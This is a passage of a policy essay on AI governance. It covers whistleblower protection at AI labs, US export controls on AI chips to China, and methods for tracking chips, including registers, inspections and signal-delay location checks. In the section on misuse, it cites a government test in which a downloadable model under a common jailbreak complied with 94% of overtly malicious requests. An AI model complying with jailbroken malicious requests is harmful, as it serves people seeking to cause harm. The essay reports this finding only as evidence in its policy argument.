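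People who reveal internal documents face greater risks. San Francisco Public Press cites a December 2025 Washington Post report about former Meta employees who accused the company of profiting from political propaganda and courting the Chinese government. Meta's legal tactics left them with years of unemployment and financial hardship, despite extensive press coverage.

### Where the two groups agree, and where they stop

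Moderates can support whistleblower protection because it doesn't slow development, and a company that handles risks well should rarely be reported. Winter and Bullock include it in their plan because governments need secure ways to receive information from insiders. Pessimists value it because employees see models before release and can contradict the company's account. Kokotajlo signed the 2024 letter alongside Neel Nanda, who was still working at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that they were hopeful that people could adequately reduce the risks, which is a moderate's claim, but they also mentioned human extinction.

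Pessimists and moderates are likely to disagree about protecting employees who go public. A confidential report to an official is enough for a moderate who trusts the official to act. But LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Someone who thinks disaster is likely may see little point in warning an office that can't stop it, and would want the public to know. Gitau and colleagues propose a compromise that protects public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. It would still exclude classified information.

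Companies worry most about their trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies. He said his group had taken the laboratories' concerns seriously while trying to protect the public. SB 53 reduces the risk to trade secrets by keeping reports confidential and requiring officials to consider trade secrets before passing reports on. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to let people publish model weights or source code, but a weak reason to exclude contractors from confidential reporting, because a contractor's report to the Attorney General is no more likely to leak than an employee's.

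False alarms are a more serious problem, because an employee may see only part of what a company is doing. Letting only safety staff report dangers that break no law should improve the quality of reports, as LawAI acknowledges, but it also excludes an engineer who happens to find a disabled monitoring system. SB 53 requires an employee to have reasonable grounds rather than proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy overstates the burden when she says it demands a "crystal ball". Still, someone who might lose their career will probably stay quiet if they're unsure. Officials who can tell a serious report from a mistaken one would be a better safeguard against false alarms. The California Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, but one person may not be enough.

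A company could also object that an employee who wants to stop all frontier development might present that opinion as a whistleblower report. The word "specific" in SB 53 limits this. An investigator can check a report that managers switched off monitoring during a particular training run, but a claim that superintelligence will probably kill everyone is an opinion about the whole industry. Hubinger's public statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence is harder to classify. It is a factual claim about one company, but whether it describes a substantial danger depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is and how hard it would be to control. A court deciding whether to protect a similar claim would face the same dispute that divides pessimists from moderates.

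## Export controls on AI chips and the different reasons for supporting them

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Some moderates support these export controls because they want American companies to stay ahead, while some pessimists support them because they could make it easier to stop everyone from developing advanced AI.

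### How the controls work

Only a few companies can design or make leading AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design them in the United States, TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and firms such as Samsung and Micron supply memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments could therefore restrict the whole supply if they cooperated. The United States can also restrict part of it alone, because its rules cover some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

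The rules identify advanced chips by their performance, mainly their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

Any threshold gives companies an incentive to design a chip that falls just below it. The 2022 rule limited the combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links, and sold it to Chinese companies until the US government restricted that chip too in 2023. Amodei recalled in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that AI developers had noticed quite early that they could train models despite the slower links.

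Under a licence requirement, an exporter must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. A president can therefore loosen the controls by having the bureau approve more applications.

Keeping chips out of China would not work for long if Chinese companies could make equally good ones, so the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment. The restrictions apply to factories that make "advanced" chips, which for processors means using a manufacturing process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or a non-flat transistor design, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Those rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back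 its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025 the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on advanced chips, which makes it harder to order them through a front company.

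Amodei told ChinaTalk that he worried least about rented chips, because a supplier can cut off access at once. He worried more about chips a company owns, since with enough of them it can make model after model, and more still about chipmaking equipment and factories.

### From the first rule to the H200

The bureau published its first rule on AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022 and tightened it in October 2023 and December 2024. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Anthropic supported the rule in a submission that also asked for a crackdown on smuggling. Microsoft and Oracle opposed it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which was never enforced.

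The next dispute was over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules. It is poorly suited to training but good at inference, which means running models that have already been trained. Amodei urged a ban in early 2025, arguing that newer "reasoning" models increasingly depend on inference. The government banned H20 exports in April 2025, as the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts, but later resumed licences.

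In December 2025 Trump went further, announcing that he would approve licences for the H200, a much stronger chip. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. New licensing terms reopened sales in January 2026. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the small think tank BISI, attributes the change to pressure from Beijing, which had restricted exports of minerals that American industry needs.

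Defenders of selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China called the sales harmless because both chips were a generation behind Nvidia's best. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* disagrees, arguing that Chinese companies can serve customers around the world without the newest chips if they have enough H20s and H200s.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. The 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't specify whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

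The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, concerns export controls on AI chips. It calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term, so its "SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give a company from China or another restricted country access to a large amount of computing power. A company's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule's text covers data centres "wherever located", although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) summarises it as a restriction on data centres in arms-embargoed nations. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send the chips to a data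 centre in Japan that will rent a large amount of computing power to a Beijing company, just as it would for one in Malaysia.

The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips by TechCrunch's calculation (reported in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). At full speed, 750 H100s do about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would need more than four years to reach the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 applies. The rule therefore leaves room for small projects while restricting the large rentals that frontier training requires. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading a training run over many sites.

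Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, whoever the final customer is. American companies are exempt from this part but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Some examples show how the two requirements combine:

- A Japanese data centre that rents 500 H200s to a Shanghai company stays under the threshold, so its supplier needs no licence.
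- If the same data centre rents out 1,000, its supplier needs a licence.
- A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia needs one even if it serves only Malaysian customers.
- If the Japanese centre starts with local customers and later rents 1,000 chips to the Shanghai company, the centre has to get the licence itself.

Data centres that already rent out more than the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face future export restrictions. Suppliers must ask about their customers' customers, and if a data centre refuses to answer, they must resolve that warning sign before shipping. The rule exempts recommendation systems like those used by online shops and social media companies. This exemption could be hard to police, since the same chips can also train language models.

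The rule also appears to let Chinese companies keep renting chips inside the United States, because a sale from Nvidia to an American data centre isn't an export and the bureau's summary refers to overseas data centres. The bureau will review applications case by case, so it could approve most of them.

The rule may be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service wasn't subject to export rules. The bureau had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. According to the National Law Review, the bureau now says large rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, although some data centres thought they were following the law.

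Congress could settle the matter by passing that bill, which was still a proposal in November. Two other bills address different weaknesses. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales, so a president could not reopen sales as easily as Trump did with the H200. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export-control bills in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

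### Four reasons to support the controls

**Keeping democracies ahead.** Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for it. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and the company fears that AI could remove that limit. It therefore wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Chip controls are the obvious tool because, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, China meaningfully lags only on compute. Someone who saw no risk of AI escaping human control could accept this whole argument.

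Amodei also argues that export controls could give the United States more time to make AI safe. He told ChinaTalk that if China and the United States are neck and neck, neither has time to be careful. A country can stay ahead by accelerating, which leaves less time for safety, or by holding its rival back, which leaves more. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

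**Denying military use and misuse** is the government's official reason for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's access to chips "critical for military advantage", and the new rule lists concerns including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In testimony quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026), the think-tank chair Dmitri Alperovitch compared selling China the best AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race.

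Anthropic adds that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreak, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But chip controls don't remove access to a model that anyone can already download, and a single criminal needs few chips to run it.

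In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI, which wants an international halt, Barnett and Scher (2025) reject a race for American dominance as highly dangerous. But they note that efforts to stop advanced AI spreading, including export controls, also "strengthen global readiness to impose a Halt if needed". Governments could enforce a halt by finding and counting AI chips, as long as a few companies make all of them. They would lose that means of control if China built a full supply chain of its own.

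Some supporters also hope that export controls will slow AI down. The controls slow China, but American companies set the pace at the frontier, and when chips are scarce, those companies may get the chips that Nvidia can't sell in China. This also gives them a commercial reason to support the controls, and chip shortages changed some companies' minds about them, according to Chris Miller's opinion article in The Washington Post, *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. Pessimists who want a slowdown everywhere therefore have a better case for the controls as preparation than as a way to slow AI down.

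Amodei shares some of that interest in preparation. He has listed export controls and transparency laws among policies that "preserve optionality" because they leave governments more choices later, though he also called these measures "not enough".

### Four decisions that divide the supporters

The table shows what each reason implies for four decisions. Each entry follows from that reason alone, though people who hold it may have other reasons too.

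| | Keep democracies ahead | Gain a lead to spend on safety | Deny military use and misuse | Keep chips countable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell weaker chips to China | No, unless the chips stay far enough behind | No, because sales shrink the lead | Only if the chips are useless for military work | No, unless inspectors can follow them |
| Relax controls if China accepts inspections | No, because China would catch up | Perhaps, if China verifiably slows down too | Only if inspections cover military sites | Yes, if the inspections cover all large data centres |
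| Limit American companies too | Only if the lead survives | Yes, because otherwise nobody spends the lead | Little reason to | Yes |
| Control chips sent to allies | Only to stop them reaching China | Only to stop them reaching China | Only to stop diversion | Yes, everywhere |

One possible compromise is to sell China only weaker chips, and the Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes a version in which the permitted performance rises as the frontier moves. That might suit someone who only wants China to stay a generation behind, but it suits MIRI's purpose badly because each chip sold is one more that would have to be found later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the H200's licence conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

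Trading chips for inspections would divide supporters of export controls most sharply. Suppose Washington offered to sell H200s freely if Beijing let inspectors into every large data centre. Someone preparing for a halt should be tempted, since a halt would need those inspections and the chips would at least be in known places. For someone who wants to stay ahead, the deal would give away the advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and his November essay pairs this with "holding the line on export controls". He would apparently negotiate about safety without offering chips in return.

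Amodei has moved closer to the pessimists on limits for American companies. In his September essay, he asks companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits to "unchecked" progress, which he thinks is possible without losing the American lead. Modest safety rules would reduce that lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. A 2% loss would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold. Selling China large numbers of H200s could easily reduce it by more, and so would an American halt unless China also stopped.

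The November rule is meant to keep chips from reaching China through other countries, so its exemption for American companies in the five listed countries makes sense. Enforcing a halt, however, would require counting those companies' chips too. Their monthly reports would help, whatever the government's reason for requiring them.

### What the controls have done to China

Chinese AI companies are short of chips. Zhipu had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of the previous daily number when demand overwhelmed its servers, and DeepSeek's service often degrades under load, according to the Asia Society. Export controls explain only part of the shortage. In April 2026 the researcher Kyle Chan told the House committee on competition with China that both the controls and limited capital constrained Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups.

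Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, can't yet fill the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's percentage could halve even if its output grew by half, as long as Nvidia's tripled. BISI says Huawei can make its best chips only in the hundreds of thousands, while Nvidia makes millions. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the comparison would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Huawei to be able to fill the gap.

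The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Chan put the American lead in models at "several months or more", and Anthropic gives a similar estimate but stresses the uncertainty. Anthropic attributes the small gap to loopholes and to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. That may well be right, but it makes the success of the controls hard to test, because supporters can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame the loopholes if they keep up.

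The small lead is a problem for Amodei's plan. Six months of safety work would leave 18 months of a two-year lead but only one month of a seven-month lead. Anthropic wants tighter controls first because its target lead of 12 to 24 months would make the plan workable. Someone who expects the danger within a year or two can reasonably ask whether that lead will exist in time.

Smuggling is harder to measure than Huawei's output. In early 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 advanced chips, including about 10,000 H100s that it could not have bought legally in China. Amodei told ChinaTalk that these figures were unconfirmed and that DeepSeek might have used a shell company abroad. Ten thousand H100s have about 13 times the computing power that triggers the new rule's licence requirement for rentals.

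Amodei argued that the controls never aimed to prevent purchases of that size. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is much harder to hide. But according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, chips keep reaching banned countries mainly because officials can't track them at scale. An estimate for one company also doesn't show how many others have done the same. Untracked chips matter even more for MIRI's purpose than for Anthropic's, because ten thousand smuggled chips barely change the balance between two countries, but a future inspector wouldn't know about them.

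### Racing, trust and China's own chips

Some people in AI safety think the controls intensify the race that makes AI dangerous. When Zvi (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, complained that the government was losing the AI race in the name of winning it, the researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was a surprisingly common mistake in the AI safety community, which he called "jumping down the slippery slope". People who think a race is disastrous can end up advising on how to win it. The Cairo Review, which is outside that community, argues that a US-China AI race will have no winners.

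Amodei argues that the United States and China will race by default, and that a lead at least gives one of them room to slow down. But a lead over China doesn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other. Amodei expects laws to solve that problem, since one law can bind every American company. No federal law does so yet, and he didn't ask the industry to slow down until September 2026, nearly four years after the first controls. He says earlier pauses would have achieved little, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Even if he is right, export controls give companies time for safety work but don't require them to do it.

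Another objection is that the controls damage the trust an agreement would need. On an online forum, *alesziegler's quick takes* argues that China might accept an equal ceiling for both countries but has no good reason to accept a permanently inferior position. Others worry that the United States is using a kind of measure against China that it normally reserves for outcast states. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that Washington should stop antagonising Beijing, which gives the objection some support.

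Supporters reply that China won't agree to a pause without pressure, and that the controls give the United States something to offer in return. The United States and China agreed on an incident hotline in September 2026 while chip controls were in force, so the controls haven't prevented all cooperation, though a hotline is a much smaller concession than a pause. The bargaining argument works only if the United States is willing to give up the controls, and someone who wants a permanent lead can't honestly offer that. China also has bargaining power through its minerals.

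The oldest objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia argues that Huawei gains a customer for every chip Nvidia can't sell in China. Barnett and Scher list Chinese domestic chip production among the possible side effects of controls, along with pushing allies away and spurring Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. They add that if China makes its own chips, outsiders can't push for monitoring to be built into them.

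Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that selling chips may not slow that effort much, because Beijing can limit imports or make companies buy Chinese chips alongside imported ones. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030.

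That reply supports Amodei's position better than MIRI's. Barnett and Scher write that a halt might have to last for decades. A Chinese chip industry that matures in the late 2030s would do so during the halt. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper warns that controlling chips will become much less promising if the supply chain spreads before governments act. For pessimists, the controls are therefore useful mainly if they lead to an agreement soon, and they could make matters worse if they don't.

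People who expect slower progress doubt the controls for a different reason. Brookings argues that the United States must weigh any technical advantage against other interests, such as keeping the world using American technology, and that badly designed controls have often backfired. If superintelligence is decades away, a lead of several months seems too small to justify losing the Chinese market for years, but the same lead could matter a great deal if superintelligence might arrive by 2030.

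The government hasn't chosen between these views. The Institute for Security and Technology says policymakers have yet to define what end state the controls are supposed to reach. The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the existing limits, but it doesn't commit the government to keeping those limits where they are.

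## Tracking where AI chips are

Export controls work only if officials can find out where a chip goes after its first sale, and often even the seller doesn't know. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). Governments and chipmakers could track chips with a register of sales and owners, physical inspections, or a timing test that shows roughly where a chip is.

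### How chips go missing

Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* explains that Nvidia tells its direct customers to obey the export rules but sees very little of what happens after that. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that diversion happens with "our customers' customers' customer".

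American prosecutors described one such chain in a complaint filed in March 2026. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), they allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of equipment went through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China in unmarked boxes during a few weeks of April and May 2025. Assuming a price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $510 million would buy about 13,000 chips, or 17 times the number that triggers the new licence requirement for rentals. No court has yet found the defendants guilty.

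Other smuggling cases are smaller. In late 2025 the Justice Department said it had shut down a $160 million operation that smuggled Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*. In November 2025 it indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia. Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, so they can't show how much goes undetected.

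### A register of sales and owners

A register would list every advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and the building it is in. The manufacturer would make the first entry, and each later owner would have to record any sale or move.

Suppose Nvidia sells 8,000 chips to a server maker, which puts eight in each server and sells all 1,000 servers to a data centre in Malaysia. If the data centre records only 900 servers, 800 chips are unaccounted for. Investigators would know to question the server maker and the data centre, without having to find any of the chips in China.

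Owners write the register's entries, so a smuggler can lie. The data centre could record all 1,000 servers and still send 100 to China. A register therefore needs some way to check that the chips are where their owners say they are.

The United States already has parts of a register, but these records don't follow each chip from owner to owner. Export licences record where chips are supposed to go, and the November rule requires monthly reports from American companies in five countries.

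### Physical inspection

An inspector can visit a data centre, open the servers and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records. If 10% of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.9^20). If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 18%, so a small theft would probably go unnoticed.

Inspections also depend on access. Nvidia visited a Malaysian data centre linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and major Nvidia customer, but couldn't open certain boxes. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified that the company then stopped shipments. Megaspeed has been on Nvidia's no-sale list since the summer of 2025, and the Justice Department is investigating whether it diverted chips. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it did. The blocked inspection is grounds for suspicion and led Nvidia to stop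 supplying Megaspeed, but it couldn't show what was in the boxes.

Smugglers can also fool inspectors with replica servers, as prosecutors allege they did in the March case. Counting boxes would not expose the replicas, but requiring each chip to prove its identity electronically would, because a replica can't give the correct response.

### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification uses the time a message takes to reach a chip and come back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a server sends a question and the answer returns within 2 ms, the signal has had at most 1 ms for each direction, so the chip is no more than 200 km away. In general:

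Greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

Johor is the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. A chip in a Johor data centre 30 km from a server in Singapore needs only 0.3 ms for the round trip, which leaves 1.7 ms for network equipment, indirect cables and the chip's own calculation. The same chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 ms. Faster equipment couldn't hide the difference. Even a radio signal, which travels at about 300 km per ms, would take more than 17 ms. (A cautious inspector would allow for radio and treat a 2 ms reply as proof that the chip is within 300 km.)

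| Chip's location | Approximate distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip through fibre | Can it meet a 2 ms limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor data centre | 30 km | 0.3 ms | Yes |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | No |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14.3 ms | No |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | No |

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be busy or the cable may take a long detour. These problems can only add time, so the server can query the chip a hundred times and count only the fastest reply. If 99 replies take 9 ms and one takes 1.6 ms, the chip passes. A legal chip in Kuala Lumpur can't meet the limit from a server in Singapore and needs a closer one.

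Because a smuggled chip can be kept from replying to location checks, a tracking rule has to put the burden on owners. Each chip might have to give one fast reply a month from its declared location, and officials would investigate any that didn't.

If any computer could answer the location test, a smuggler could leave one machine in Johor to reply for a thousand chips in Shenzhen. Each chip therefore needs its own secret cryptographic key, stored in the hardware at the factory. If all the chips shared one key, a single chip in Johor could sign for the rest. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that serial number. The random number has to be new each time, or someone could resend an old answer.

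Signing takes time too. If it takes 1.5 ms, a 2 ms limit leaves only 0.5 ms for travel, and the server can verify chips only within 50 km. Inspectors would need to set the limit for each type of chip, and tighter limits would require more servers.

The method can fail if somebody extracts a chip's key, tampers with the hardware or takes control of the server that does the timing. A chip could also pass a test and leave the next day, so the tests have to be frequent. The tests also work badly near borders. Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is about 250 km from Taipei, so a Taipei server would need to time replies very precisely to tell a chip in Taiwan from one in Fuzhou. Georgetown's CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough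 to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to identify a building.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tool for this is called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 of its data-centre GPUs, the chips used for AI.

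The announcement didn't give a start date, specify which generations of chips it covers, or say what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) says Nvidia "plans to require" the tool, so foreign neoclouds may not have had to use it since the announcement.

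Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. A small program on each server reports the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and faulty connections to an Nvidia service. The tool also reports whether all the machines have the same software, and on newer chips it can check for tampering. The chip signs measurements of its configuration with a built-in certificate, and Nvidia's service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says these checks run daily or on demand.

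It is less clear how the tool establishes a chip's location. Nvidia's technical description from May 2026 says that operators can see their servers grouped by site, but it doesn't describe a test of whether the chips are there. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, drawing on Reuters, reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a feature that estimated location from communication delays. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which cites The Register, lists network delay among the data that the chips sign for Fleet Intelligence. So the tool probably includes some form of delay test, but according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it would verify locations in an audit.

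The signed checks work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool can monitor the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation, but can't verify them this way. The $160 million smuggling case involved those older chips, and smugglers can still sell them. If a rule relied on signatures, officials would have to inspect the older chips in person.

The 100,000 chips with Fleet Intelligence are also a small share of the millions of AI chips Nvidia makes. TecnoAndroid points out that the number of chips with the software doesn't show how well it prevents diversion. Nvidia hasn't reported a case in which Fleet Intelligence caught a smuggler.

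Location tests also can't show who is renting a chip, so the November rule on rented chips, which Nvidia says it will apply worldwide, still depends on data centres checking their customers.

### How Nvidia's position changed

Nvidia long argued for light export controls, and an industry group it belonged to had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. When Chinese regulators asked in 2025 whether the H20 chip contained hidden access, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, replied in a blog post that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. That December, Nvidia said its monitoring software was optional and its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline it.

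Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after revelations of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she did, and he says he doesn't believe she was a spy. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026). A week later Nvidia announced the tracking requirement and created the post of chief compliance officer. It also asked Congress to write the rule on rented chips into law and said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips companies could sell to "countries of concern". Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*, an AFP report, calls this a major policy shift.

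Some of the change came before the scandal. Exame reports that by 6 November Nvidia required Fleet Intelligence for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status. Smuggling prosecutions and pending bills had given it good reason to do so. The resignation probably made Nvidia extend the requirement faster and further, and Huang's testimony made it much harder for the company to keep saying, as he had, that there was no evidence of diversion.

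The new arrangement still relies on Nvidia to check its own customers. Nvidia gains from every sale, so it has a reason not to check them too closely. Its new compliance and security chiefs will report to Huang, although the compliance officer will also report to the board. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked in his opening statement whether companies could be entrusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia can stop selling to a customer whose chips go missing, which would hurt a cloud company that wants next year's chips but have little effect on a front company that planned to place only one order.

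### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn tracking from a company policy into a federal requirement. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026:

- The Commerce Department would have to require location verification for advanced AI chips, to keep them out of places where they aren't allowed.
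- Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they had credible information that someone had diverted their products.
- The department would study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer.

Without the reporting duty, companies choose when to tell officials what they suspect. If the law had been in force when Nvidia couldn't open the boxes in Malaysia, the company would have had to decide whether that counted as credible information, and a cautious lawyer would probably have told it to report.

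In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland describes the technical requirement a little differently, as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. The difference could matter a great deal because a delay test provides evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty, whereas an inventory system might collect only what owners report. The Commerce Department would settle this when it wrote the detailed rules.

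Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, are sponsoring the bill in the House. By 11 November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them.

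Scott approved including all three bills in the final defence package on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing. His was the last approval they needed, and Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little. As of 4 December neither chamber had passed the final package, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Its chances are good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

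### Catching smugglers or preparing for a halt

Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that whatever people think of AI regulation, she hadn't met anyone who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Preventing that is reason enough for many moderates to support tracking. They want to know when a chip leaves its licensed location, so that officials can punish the smuggler and cut off the supplier.

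Pessimists also want a register of chips, so that governments could enforce a halt. They want it early because owners would have a strong reason to hide chips once a government announced a halt. Still, the pessimists' and moderates' purposes need quite different registers.

| | To catch smugglers | To enforce a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported chips | All advanced chips, including those in the United States and those sold years ago |
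| Makers covered | American companies | Every maker, including Chinese ones |
| Who can see the records | The Commerce Department | A body that rival governments trust |
| Location needed | The country | The building |
| Missing chips it can tolerate | Some, if large thefts still show up | Very few |
| Information about use | Who is renting the chips | What the chips are computing |

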